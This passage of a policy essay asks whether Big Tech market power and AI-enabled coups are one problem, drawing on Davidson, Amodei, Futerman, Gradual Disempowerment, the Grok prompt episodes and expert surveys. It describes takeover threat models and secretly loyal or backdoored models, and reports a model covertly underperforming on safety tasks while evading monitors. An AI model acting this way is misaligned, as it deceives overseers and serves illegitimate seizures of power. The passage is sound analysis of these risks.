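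Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup, even though they build fighter jets. He attributes this to their weapons needing soldiers to operate them, and to governments buying from several manufacturers, who would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a market with only one leading AI company would remove the second.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines strong AI with autocratic government and a surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI came next, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres, whose governments could seize them. He then called AI companies "the next tier of risk", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They have the data centres,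 models and expertise, and some could try to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He thinks they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Amodei's list covers more than coups. It includes governments that could use AI to repress their own people or dominate other countries, whereas Davidson and his co-authors ask who could take over a state from within. This partly explains why company leaders rank lower on his list. He also has an interest in the order, because putting China first supports the chip export restrictions he favours, which hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. But he also told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in his own industry, "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

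### How a small lead could become a monopoly

Many of these scenarios need one group to have much better AI than anyone else. In 2025 many organisations were close behind the leaders, so safety researchers have to explain how a wide gap could open.

*AI-enabled coups* argues that AI could take over AI research. Better AI would do better research, which would produce better AI, and the first company to complete this loop could pull far ahead of its rivals. The paper cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after full automation.

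Suppose company A automates its research in January and company B does so in May. By May, A has made three years' worth of progress. Davidson and his co-authors compare this gap to the one between GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and ChatGPT. Amodei writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

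What happens after May depends on how long the acceleration lasts. If both companies keep going at the faster pace, B stays behind by three years' worth of progress. If A runs into limits, B catches up after about four months. A would then have only a brief monopoly on superintelligence, unless it used those months to make its lead permanent, for example by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on its rivals or sabotaging their work. Davidson's estimate also leaves a 60% chance of a smaller jump.

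Even without this loop, the cost of frontier AI could reduce the number of competitors, or a government could merge them into a single project. However, *AI-enabled coups* cites a dataset in which four groups had trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty had done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability was also falling about threefold a year, so groups with less money could often match a frontier model one or two years later. This would keep prices down and prevent a lasting monopoly on any one level of ability, but it would offer little protection against a coup that took a few months.

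### How well the premises hold up

Only a few companies have led in AI, and none has kept the lead to itself. According to *AI-enabled coups*, by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. On two mathematics tests, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had led, though many other organisations scored nearly as well.

Hacking, one of the abilities that the coup scenarios need, is already causing concern. Amodei writes that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed that frontier models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. But in 2025 Davidson and his co-authors thought that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking them to enable a coup.

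Companies have stronger models than the public can use. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it by mid-April 2025. A delay of a few months matters little at the usual pace of progress, but in the example above company A needed only four months to get three years ahead. Outsiders also cannot test different companies' internal models side by side, so the gap between the leading companies may be larger than the gap between their public models.

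AI already does much of the programming in AI research. Amodei writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But research also requires choosing experiments and judging the results. As long as a company needs people for that work, those people could refuse to help someone seize power.

Nobody knows how long that will last. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its successors without human help. Davidson and his co-authors were more cautious in 2025, writing that people disagreed widely about whether and when AI would surpass human experts, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly happen within five or ten years.

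A limited supply of chips may slow a company that is pulling ahead of its rivals, even if AI can do all its research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in AI ability. But he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run experiments. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to divide its chips among them.

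### Doubts about the threat

Davidson and his co-authors argue that a plotter whose AI sits in a data centre could still gain physical force by taking over robots that the army already owns, and that a small part of an army can be enough to seize power. Davidson is less sure about a plotter who has superior AI but no loyal systems in the armed forces. He told AXRP that the case for success would then depend on more "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligence could invent, such as extremely powerful drones from a few automated factories.

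General-purpose AI is still clumsy with robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A secret robot army would also need materials, factories and electricity, which are hard to hide. For both reasons, building a robot army is the least convincing route to seizing power for now. An elected leader who replaces officials with AI doesn't need robots, at least until someone resists with force.

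Armies and governments might also adopt AI too slowly for this to happen. Davidson and his co-authors expect armies to be careful, but they think competition between countries will push armies to automate, especially if AI makes weapons improve very fast. In a crisis, leaders could worry more about the enemy than about a hypothetical coup. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would help, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. The agreement would also have to cover more than the decision to fire, because otherwise one person could command an entire robot army without breaking the rule, and could use it to stage a coup.

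A plotter also needs the AI to obey. OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16% when the same kind of work was described as improving AI's abilities. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If a company's own model can quietly do worse at work it has doubts about, a chief executive cannot be certain that it would help with a coup. The finding is also a problem for inspectors, because it shows that monitoring can miss hidden behaviour.

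Davidson argues that a plotter only has to believe the AI is obedient. A president who knew it was unreliable would be unwise to give it an army, but if he wrongly trusted it, he could still carry out the coup and lose power to the AI later.

The evidence that AI would be good at politics is thin. Davidson was surprised by an experiment on Reddit in which AI-written comments were among the most persuasive. But he was describing it from memory, and the researchers were unlikely to publish it because they had broken the forum's rules. He expected AI to learn strategic planning later than coding and mathematics, because programs can check answers in those fields immediately, while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail. AI's rapid progress in mathematics since then is therefore weak evidence that it could plan a coup.

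Rivals could use their own AI to resist. *AI-enabled coups* accepts that a takeover would be hard if everyone had similar capabilities, so it recommends sharing them widely, among other safeguards. But access may not stay equal, and opponents cannot prepare for capabilities they do not know about. The threat from a single company therefore depends heavily on its capability lead. If the leading companies stay close together, a chief executive who attacked the government would probably face defenders with AI of similar strength. A head of state depends less on such a lead. Davidson thinks presidents could succeed without better AI than anyone else, just by getting AI loyal to them into the armed forces, because the plan is obvious and does not need a brilliant strategist. Competition between AI companies would not prevent this if they all sold the government systems that put the president's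 orders above the law.

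## Are both the same failure of accountability?

A warehouse worker whose quota is set by an algorithm could not hold the person in charge to account, and neither could a citizen whose president commands an army of robots. Some writers conclude that the critics and the safety researchers are describing one problem. Both sides dislike concentrated power, but this claim also implies that one condition produces both dangers, and that people who disagree about AI's future could work together to remove it.

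### The case for one problem

Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from work on solar geoengineering, made this case in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The argument has four premises:

1. AI causes harm only because people choose to build it and put it to use.
2. A few companies make those choices for everyone, with almost no oversight.
3. They do so whether today's AI is a crude text predictor or close to superintelligence.
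4. Curbing the companies' power to decide alone would reduce both the present harms and the risk of catastrophe.

Futerman concludes that the critics and the safety researchers have the same opponent and should join forces, whatever they think AI will be able to do.

Futerman's most unusual claim is that AI's capability makes little difference. Futerman points out that even a crude system could cause a catastrophe if a government connected it to its nuclear weapons. And if superintelligence never arrives, companies can still use the promise of it to dismiss the harm they do now. Both camps should therefore want slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny, which they could pursue through competition law, lawsuits and limits on computing power. Futerman says much smaller coalitions held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade.

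Companies face more oversight than the argument implies, since they answer to courts and regulators for many things. But in 2023 they did not need any public body's approval to train a more capable model, and that is the decision Futerman most wants to take away from them. A more serious weakness is that the argument infers what would reduce the harm from who makes the decisions. One company can be responsible for two problems that need different solutions, as the owner of the Port Neches plant was.

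### Power that nobody has abused

Futerman starts from harm, but no AI-enabled coup has happened, and a company may treat its users well for years. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains what could be wrong even without harm. He says that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices whenever he likes, without having to consider the other's interests, even if he never interferes.

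A standard example is the slave of a kind master. The master never punishes the slave, who may live comfortably. But the comfort lasts only as long as the master's good mood, so the slave has to keep pleasing him. A fair tax, by contrast, interferes with people by taking their money, but it does not dominate them if they control the government that sets it.

A ride-hailing driver may earn a decent wage today and still depend on a pay formula that the company can change tomorrow without explanation. Citizens whose president controlled an army of obedient robots would similarly depend on his goodwill, even if he never used the robots against them. On Pettit's view, then, part of the wrong that safety researchers fear would exist before any coup, and a critic could object to such an army without predicting that the president would use it.

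Domination comes in degrees. The driver can look for other work, but the citizen has no alternative to the army. Pettit also distinguishes domination by private people, such as employers, from domination by the state. He wants the state to protect people from the first, and a constitution to stop the state from dominating them itself.

Pettit's theory gives good grounds for calling Big Tech market power and AI-enabled seizures of power the same kind of wrong. They may still have different causes, so a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other. Better door locks, for example, prevent burglary but not embezzlement, though both are theft.

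### How small losses of control add up

A shared cause would be more plausible if present harms could grow into a catastrophe, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that they could. She calls a risk decisive if the catastrophe comes in one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence overpowering humanity, and accumulative if many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock. A society might survive manipulated news, cyberattacks, surveillance or lost jobs individually, but together they could leave people so distrustful and institutions so weak that an attack on the power grid leads to collapse.

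Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar chain in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that cannot cooperate cannot deal with threats to humanity's survival. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that safety researchers neglect such chains because these are harder to model than a single disaster, but add that this needs empirical research.

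Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks also applies to coups. A military coup is decisive, while the gradual removal of checks on an elected leader is accumulative. But small harms do not always accumulate. The Dutch benefits scandal brought down a government, and a society that reacts like that may end up with stronger institutions. Nobody has measured whether small harms more often accumulate or lead to stronger institutions.

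*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, proposes a more specific cause. It argues that people could lose control of their societies, without a plot or a rebellious AI, if economies and states stop needing them. Economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because employers need workers, who can strike; businesses need customers, who can shop elsewhere; and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can withhold their cooperation. If AI does the work and produces the wealth, people lose this leverage. A company or country that keeps people in their jobs anyway may lose out to competitors that do not, so this could happen without anyone wanting it. The losses can also reinforce each other, for instance if companies that no longer need workers spend their profits on lobbying against laws that protect workers.

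AI's ability to replace people is the best candidate for a shared cause. The technology that lets an employer ignore a strike could also let a plotter ignore soldiers who refuse to fire. But this is a different cause from Futerman's. If the underlying problem is that people are no longer needed, curbing a few powerful companies will not solve it, because a hundred small companies could replace their workers just as thoroughly. Competition between them might even speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore supports a connection between the two worries, but it weakens the case that the companies' power is what connects them.

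In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, one of Tom Davidson's co-authors on *AI-enabled coups*, calls today's inequality of power a problem in its own right. She notes that the three richest men are worth over $1 trillion and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, she describes a possible halfway point. AI makes Americans so rich that they elect whichever candidate offers the nicest material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. In this scenario, elections continue and nobody stages a coup, but voters no longer control major decisions.

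If that could happen, market power and a coup would be two ends of a range with real cases in between. But Hadshar's story is only an illustration, and historians would have to establish whether wealth has ever bought that much control.

### Who decides what Grok says

Two events of 2025 seem to fall in that range. One involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Like other chatbots, Grok follows a system prompt, standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation. xAI can change the prompt quickly and cheaply because it does not have to retrain the model.

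In February, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. On 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about things like baseball. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change was unauthorised and violated its "internal policies and core values". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

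None of these promises limited what Musk himself could order. When a user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok then named low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, as WBUR (2025) reported. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect". Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. Around the same time, Fortune reported that Grok's prompt included an instruction to assume the media were biased, and that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

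The New York Times measured the overall effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under each of the prompts xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts probably caused most of the slant. But Musk's control was imperfect. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

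Both camps can see their own worry in this. To a critic, Musk could change the politics of a widely used source of information overnight, and its users had no say. Safety researchers noted users' discovery in July that a new version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the episode to illustrate what an undisclosed loyalty could look like in a product that people already use.

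Market power had little to do with it, however. Grok competed with ChatGPT, Gemini and others, and users who disliked its answers could leave. Musk could change Grok because he controlled the company that made it, and he would have had the same control over a much smaller company. The case supports Futerman's complaint about unilateral decisions but not the idea that monopoly is the cause.

It also shows the limits of a shared check. Outsiders caught the February change because they could read the prompt. If xAI had instead trained a loyalty into the model's parameters, reading the prompt would not have revealed it, just as the fence monitors at Port Neches could not detect polymer inside the pipes.

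The stakes would be higher if governments relied on such a model. Salvaggio (2025), in *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of 'Administrative Error'*, points out that whoever controls a model can change its prompt at any time, and that outsiders depend on the company to disclose the change. The data company Palantir, which had just won $113 million in US government contracts, had agreed to build Grok into its platform. People who dislike Grok's opinions can use another chatbot, but they can't avoid Grok if the agency handling their benefit claim uses it.

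### The "AI coup" in Washington

In January 2025, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending and put Musk in charge. By February, Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and artist, was calling its work a coup "cubicle by cubicle". *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes how it would proceed. Officials first say that AI can do the civil service's work more cheaply. The AI only has to look like a plausible replacement until the civil servants have gone, taking with them the knowledge and habits that made the institution work. After that, whoever writes the system's instructions decides what the agency does. If the system breaks down, the government has to turn to the people who built it.

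Salvaggio mainly objects that this replaces political decisions with technical ones. Congress decides how the government spends its money, and its members have to debate those decisions in public. An automated system that cancels programmes as inefficient makes spending decisions without that debate.

Much of this was a forecast, but some was already happening. DOGE had tried to take over the Treasury's payment system and had effectively shut down USAID, the foreign aid agency. It had also begun searching veterans' disability records and planned a chatbot for government staff. *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites reports that DOGE had scanned federal employees' messages for hostility to Musk or Trump and wanted to merge personal data from many agencies into one database. The savings were less clear. In his June article, Salvaggio cites an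 analysis by The Atlantic in which federal spending in February and March was $86 billion, or 7%, higher than a year earlier. That total includes spending that DOGE did not control, so it is weak evidence of what the cuts saved.

"Coup" is too strong a word for this, since Musk worked for an elected president and left on 30 May, after about four months. If anyone gained lasting power over the civil service, it was Trump. The episode looks more like democratic backsliding, though whether it went that far depends on what courts and Congress did next. It is also poor evidence that a technology company can take over a state, because Musk's authority came from the president.

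Davidson fears AI good enough to replace officials who might refuse an order. Salvaggio thinks AI is bad at governing and serves mainly as an excuse for dismissing such officials. They disagree almost completely about the technology, but both fear losing officials as a check on power. This shared fear is the best support for Futerman's claim that capability makes little difference.

Poor AI can help someone dismantle a check on power, but he needs capable AI to govern without other people afterwards. A ruler who replaces his tax inspectors with a chatbot gets rid of their objections, but if the chatbot doesn't work, he also stops collecting taxes.

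### An explanation that fits too much

Unaccountable power can explain the abuses of medieval kings, colonial trading companies and factory owners as easily as it explains those involving Grok. Critics of the view that Big Tech market power and AI-enabled seizures of power are one problem can fairly say that a cause found behind nearly every abuse in history explains little about any of them. Telling companies and governments to be more accountable is good advice, but it doesn't identify what they should change.

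Futerman could reply that general causes are still worth knowing about. Poor sanitation, for example, causes many diseases, and building sewers reduces several of them at once. That reply works only if some measure would similarly reduce both dangers. Futerman's proposals vary widely in how far they would do this. Limits on computing power could slow the development of AI capable enough for a coup, but they would not help an Amazon worker contest a dismissal. Suing a company over copyright might get writers paid, but a company that lost would still control its models.

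This objection is weaker against the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* because the mechanism makes predictions that could turn out to be false, while domination is only a way of judging power. The mechanism implies that people's bargaining power should fall as AI takes over their work, and fall fastest where AI replaces them most completely. If workers and voters kept their influence in those places, the explanation would be wrong.

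### Whether people could undo the damage

People can correct many of the abuses that critics describe. Dutch families eventually got the decisions against them overturned, and a US court ruled against Google. These corrections came late and did not repair all the damage, but they happened because courts, newspapers and elections still worked. A successful coup would disable the institutions needed to reverse it, so on this view it differs in kind from a monopoly.

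AI could also make a seizure of power permanent. Davidson told AXRP that even the dictator of a weak country might stay in power indefinitely by making a deal with a stronger one. He also thinks a coup in the United States would harm people in other countries. As long as power there is divided, American companies will compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps the price down. A dictator who controlled all of them could restrict what foreigners could buy and charge them as much as possible. Political power would then have created a monopoly, whereas critics usually fear that a monopoly will gain political power.

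Defenders of the unity argument can answer with Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risks. Courts and newspapers may lose money, staff and public trust for years before a coup, partly because of the companies the critics complain about, and a coup is easier when these institutions are weak. Problems that differ greatly in severity can also share a cause, just as smoking can cause both a cough and lung cancer.

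This answers the objection that the two dangers are unrelated, but the objection still matters for the choice of remedy. Much of the law that restrains companies works after the event. A regulator finds an abuse, fines the company and orders it to stop, which also deters other companies. A check against coups has to work before the attempt, because a dictator who has succeeded can't be fined, and at that stage there may be no victim to complain and no abuse to investigate. A right to appeal against an algorithm's decision would protect a benefit claimant, but it would be useless once plotters controlled the courts.

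### When the plotter is a president

Futerman blames the companies, but the most likely plotter may be a head of state. Davidson sees arguments on both sides. A company has the advantage of building the AI, but it would have to hide what it was doing, while a president who asked for loyal AI openly would not risk being found out. If a company trained a model to be secretly loyal, a better test might expose it five years later. To prevent this, the company would have to lock away old versions of the model and delete the training records without making its own staff suspicious.

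Davidson mentions another obstacle for a company. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialised systems rather than hand all their weapons to one general-purpose model. A secretly loyal model would have to help design these systems so that they all ultimately obeyed the plotters. Military contractors would review the designs, and armies already look for sabotage by foreign spies. Davidson does not know whether a company could overcome these obstacles.

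He thinks the danger from the ruler is very large in the long run in countries such as China and Russia, because rulers there already have most of the power they would need. Curbing American technology companies would do little to reduce that danger. Even in a democracy, someone who sees the two problems as one can no longer claim that the companies are the root of both, only that both come from people who control powerful AI without a check on how they use it.

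The revised version is more accurate, and Pettit would recognise it, since he worries about domination by the state as well as by private employers. But it no longer gives the two camps the single opponent that was supposed to unite them. Critics usually turn to the government to restrain companies, which is harder if the government is the more dangerous of the two. A president would still need somebody to build the loyal AI, so a company could obstruct him by refusing. But it would need some of the independence that critics want to take away.

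### Whether fear of superintelligence helps the companies

Many critics doubt they should ally with safety researchers at all, because they think talk of superintelligence is one source of the companies' power. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes this case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or surpasses people across most tasks. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI is going to solve humanity's problems, the reasoning goes, investors should keep paying for data centres and governments should not get in the way. Eric Schmidt, for example, has dismissed the climate impact of data centres by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change.

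According to the AI Now Institute, warnings of catastrophe have the same effect. They attract customers by making flawed products seem all-powerful, and government support by suggesting that the United States must beat China to a dangerous technology. Salvaggio adds that years of lobbying about existential risk have persuaded legislators that only Silicon Valley's experts can control AI, so those experts stand to gain from any crisis.

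Müller and Spielkamp say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to how some safety researchers weigh them. On one common way of reasoning, a 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives counts as ten billion deaths, which is more than the number of people alive today. By that reasoning, no violation of anyone's rights could matter as much. They think dialogue between the camps will remain impossible as long as one side calculates this way. They also think the focus on extinction suits companies, because their profits continue if AI stays under control and won't matter to anyone if humanity dies out.

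A warning can be convenient for a company and still be true. The AI Now Institute collects many examples of the rhetoric but does not estimate how much investment or lenient regulation resulted from it. Some of its evidence that AGI is far away is also out of date. It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it dismisses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a narrow test. The best AI scored about 5% on FrontierMath's hardest tier when it appeared in July 2025, and later models have scored far higher. These scores do not show that AGI is near, but they make the institute's remark about "the shallowness of today's AI models" much harder to defend.

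The objection is also weaker against the fear of coups than against the fear of extinction. A coup would harm people alive now, so the case against it does not depend on counting future generations. A company also gains little by telling customers that its chief executive might use its product to overthrow the government. But it could gain from warnings about a coup or conquest by somebody else, particularly if they persuaded its own government to protect it from competition.

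The critics have a good point about tactics. Futerman also wants less hype, but suggests that the urgency of existential risk could help win over the public. The AI Now Institute thinks appealing to that urgency is how warnings end up helping the industry. An alliance would have to decide early whether its campaigns should mention superintelligence, and neither side could easily give way.

### How much opposition the smaller harms would justify

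One reader of Futerman's essay accepted that AI does harm but rejected the conclusion. The reader pointed out that wind farms kill some wildlife, but this does not make them bad overall. If superintelligence is a fantasy and only the smaller harms are real, AI companies may do more good than damage, and it would make sense to address the particular harms and let the companies continue their work. The reader thought that even the danger of crude AI in nuclear command called for a targeted rule rather than a general campaign against AI.

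Futerman answered that the essay was meant for people who already thought the current path was too risky. Once someone believes that, it matters much less which danger convinced them. Futerman also doubted that the expected harm from cruder AI was smaller by orders of magnitude.

This is a reasonable defence of an alliance, since people often campaign together for different reasons, but it doesn't show that there is only one problem. Someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten may want to halt the training of more capable models. Someone who thinks it is one in a million may want Amazon to change its quotas and cloud companies to let customers leave more easily, but may see no reason to halt research that could produce new medicines. Both can believe the companies have too much unaccountable power. They disagree about what to do because they disagree about what AI will be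 able to do, which is the dispute Futerman hoped to set aside.

### What AI experts expect

Specialists in AI risk take the concentration of power seriously, but the best survey of their views does not separate market power from seizures of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings with their reasons, read what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

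The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030, rating only those they knew about. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, then assuming that both made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

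If nothing changed, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe from "power centralization" at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). Only dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%, scored clearly higher. If practical efforts were made, the estimate fell to 11%. The estimate for competition between AI developers fell further, from 16.6% to 7%, so the experts seem to think that concentrated power is harder to deal with. One of them wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so the process reinforces itself. Each expert also picked the three risks that concerned them most, and 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often, by 26.8%.

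The 18% applies to the whole category of "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which covers rising inequality as well as control by a few groups, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. An expert could have been thinking of a dictatorship, or of monopolies that overcharged the world by $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues admit that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Because the questionnaire combined the two worries, a high score cannot show that experts regard them as one problem.

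The experts' estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than other experts, and earlier research found that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than skilled forecasters do. The experts disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases offer some guidance.

For most of the 24 risks, the experts thought the public and AI users were the most vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI had the greatest duty to act. Saeri and colleagues warn that developers and governments could fail together, because developers under competitive pressure may lobby for weaker rules. They attribute the persistence of concentrated power to the economics of computing and to feedback between commercial and political power. They recommend competition policy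 and labour protections because a developer's safety team cannot fix either cause. The experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply computing power and data, even though critics such as the AI Now Institute regard control of data centres as a main source of Big Tech's power.

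## Does economic dominance turn into political control?

Saeri and colleagues think concentrated power lasts partly because commercial and political power reinforce each other. If they do so strongly enough, Big Tech market power could be an early stage of the seizure of power that safety researchers fear. A company would have to turn its market power into influence over the government, and then turn that influence into control of the state. Dominant companies seek influence and sometimes get it, but companies that went on to seize a state are much harder to find. Most companies linked to coups and dictatorships either profited from someone else's seizure of power or helped carry it out.

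### The loop between money and political power

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", in which a company uses money to gain political power, then uses that power to make more money. He named it after the banking family that ruled Florence.

Zingales argues that market power makes a company more able to influence politics and gives it more need to. Where cash bribes are illegal and rare, companies often influence officials through an unspoken promise of a well-paid job later. An official will believe the promise only if the company seems likely to survive, and a dominant company usually does. A dominant company also has more to lose from a hostile government, because politicians can take away its monopoly profits with little harm to the economy if those profits come from an early start rather than from better technology.

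In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with the insurer Travelers to form Citigroup, although the law prohibited such mergers. Robert Rubin, then US Treasury Secretary, worked hard to persuade his fellow Democrats to change the law. He left office in July 1999, the day after the House of Representatives passed its version of the bill, and Citigroup hired him that October for $15 million a year. This is the pattern Zingales's theory predicts, but it does not prove an exchange of favours, because Rubin may have thought the old law was bad.

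Companies spend surprisingly little on lobbying. Google spent $16 million in 2014, about 0.02% of its revenue by Zingales's figures. He thinks a powerful company does not need to spend much, because the public is too disorganised to oppose it and officials already know who might employ them later. He suggests judging companies' influence by what they get, since nobody would measure the Mafia's influence by the bribes it pays. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, dropped an antitrust case against Google even though its staff had concluded that the company was unlawfully maintaining a monopoly. Employees of Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015.

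This argument is flawed because it can treat both high and low spending as signs of power. The commissioners dropped the Google case unanimously, and they may have doubted that they would win in court. Zingales has better evidence from banking, where a study by Thomas Lambert found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. But banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that also affect how regulators treat them.

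Zingales thinks the circle can be broken. In the late nineteenth century, American railway and oil magnates bribed politicians on a large scale. Congress then banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914 and broke up large banks and holding companies in the 1930s. He thinks the outcome depends on conditions such as independent courts, a free press and campaign finance rules. He also warns against making business too weak, because a state with no strong opponents could take property from its citizens.

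### Why the loop may have a limit

Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) modeled this loop mathematically in *Market Competition and Political Influence* and found that it stops at a certain point. In their model, two companies compete, and one has better technology. A policymaker can set a minimum technical standard that only the leader can meet, which forces its rival out. The leader then earns monopoly profits and passes some of them to the policymaker. A licensing rule that only the largest AI company could satisfy would work the same way.

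At first, a technical lead brings political protection in the form of a standard that keeps the rival out, which makes the leader more dominant. But as the lead grows, the leader needs the standard less, because the rival could not compete anyway, and so it will pay less for it. Once the lead is large enough, the policymaker does better by dropping the standard and letting the rival back in, hoping that the rival will catch up and the leader will need her help again.

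Callander and colleagues show that this can make things worse, even though it seems good for competition. The leader will lose its protection if it gets too far ahead, so it stops improving its technology just before that point. Customers are left with a protected monopoly whose product no longer gets better. If the rival gives up permanently after being shut out for long enough, the leader has less reason to hold back and invests more, but the market still ends in monopoly.

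The model shows only that a company with an enormous lead has less reason to pay for political protection, not that such a company is harmless. In the model, the company can use its technology only to make its products more cheaply, and the policymaker always keeps the power to set the rules. A frontier company whose AI was far better than anyone else's at hacking or designing weapons would not fit those assumptions.

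### Mergers and lobbying

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tested whether companies lobby more after they merge. Suppose two steelmakers persuade the government to tax imported steel. If they compete hard with each other, they will cut prices and lose much of the benefit. Merging would let them keep it, making lobbying more worthwhile.

Cowgill and his co-authors combined records of mergers, federal lobbying and campaign donations for companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 1999 to 2017. A merged company will tend to lobby more than either of its parts did alone. To avoid counting this as an effect of the merger, they added up the merging companies' lobbying and tracked the combined total before and after the merger.

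The study used two methods. One compared each group's spending before and after a merger, allowing for changes in its revenue, trends in its industry and the election calendar. The other relied on mergers coming in waves across the whole economy, with some companies more exposed to a wave than others. A company does not cause these waves, so this method reduces the risk that its own political plans explain both the merger and the lobbying.

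Both methods gave similar results. After an average merger, lobbying spending rose by between $70,000 and $180,000 per half-year, or about 15% to 35% of what merging companies typically spent. The increase was larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry, as the theory predicts. Donations through companies' political action committees (PACs), which raise money for candidates, rose by only $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and in some tests the increase was not statistically significant.

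Mergers also led some companies to enter politics for the first time. They raised the chance that a company would set up its own lobbying team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, a substantial change given that only 8% of companies lobbied at all at the start of the period. Once a company had such a team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that companies lobby to get their mergers approved. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign of extra lobbying in the six months before a merger, even when the merger was large enough that the companies had to report it to antitrust authorities. They also found no evidence that merged companies faced more political risk and were lobbying to defend themselves.

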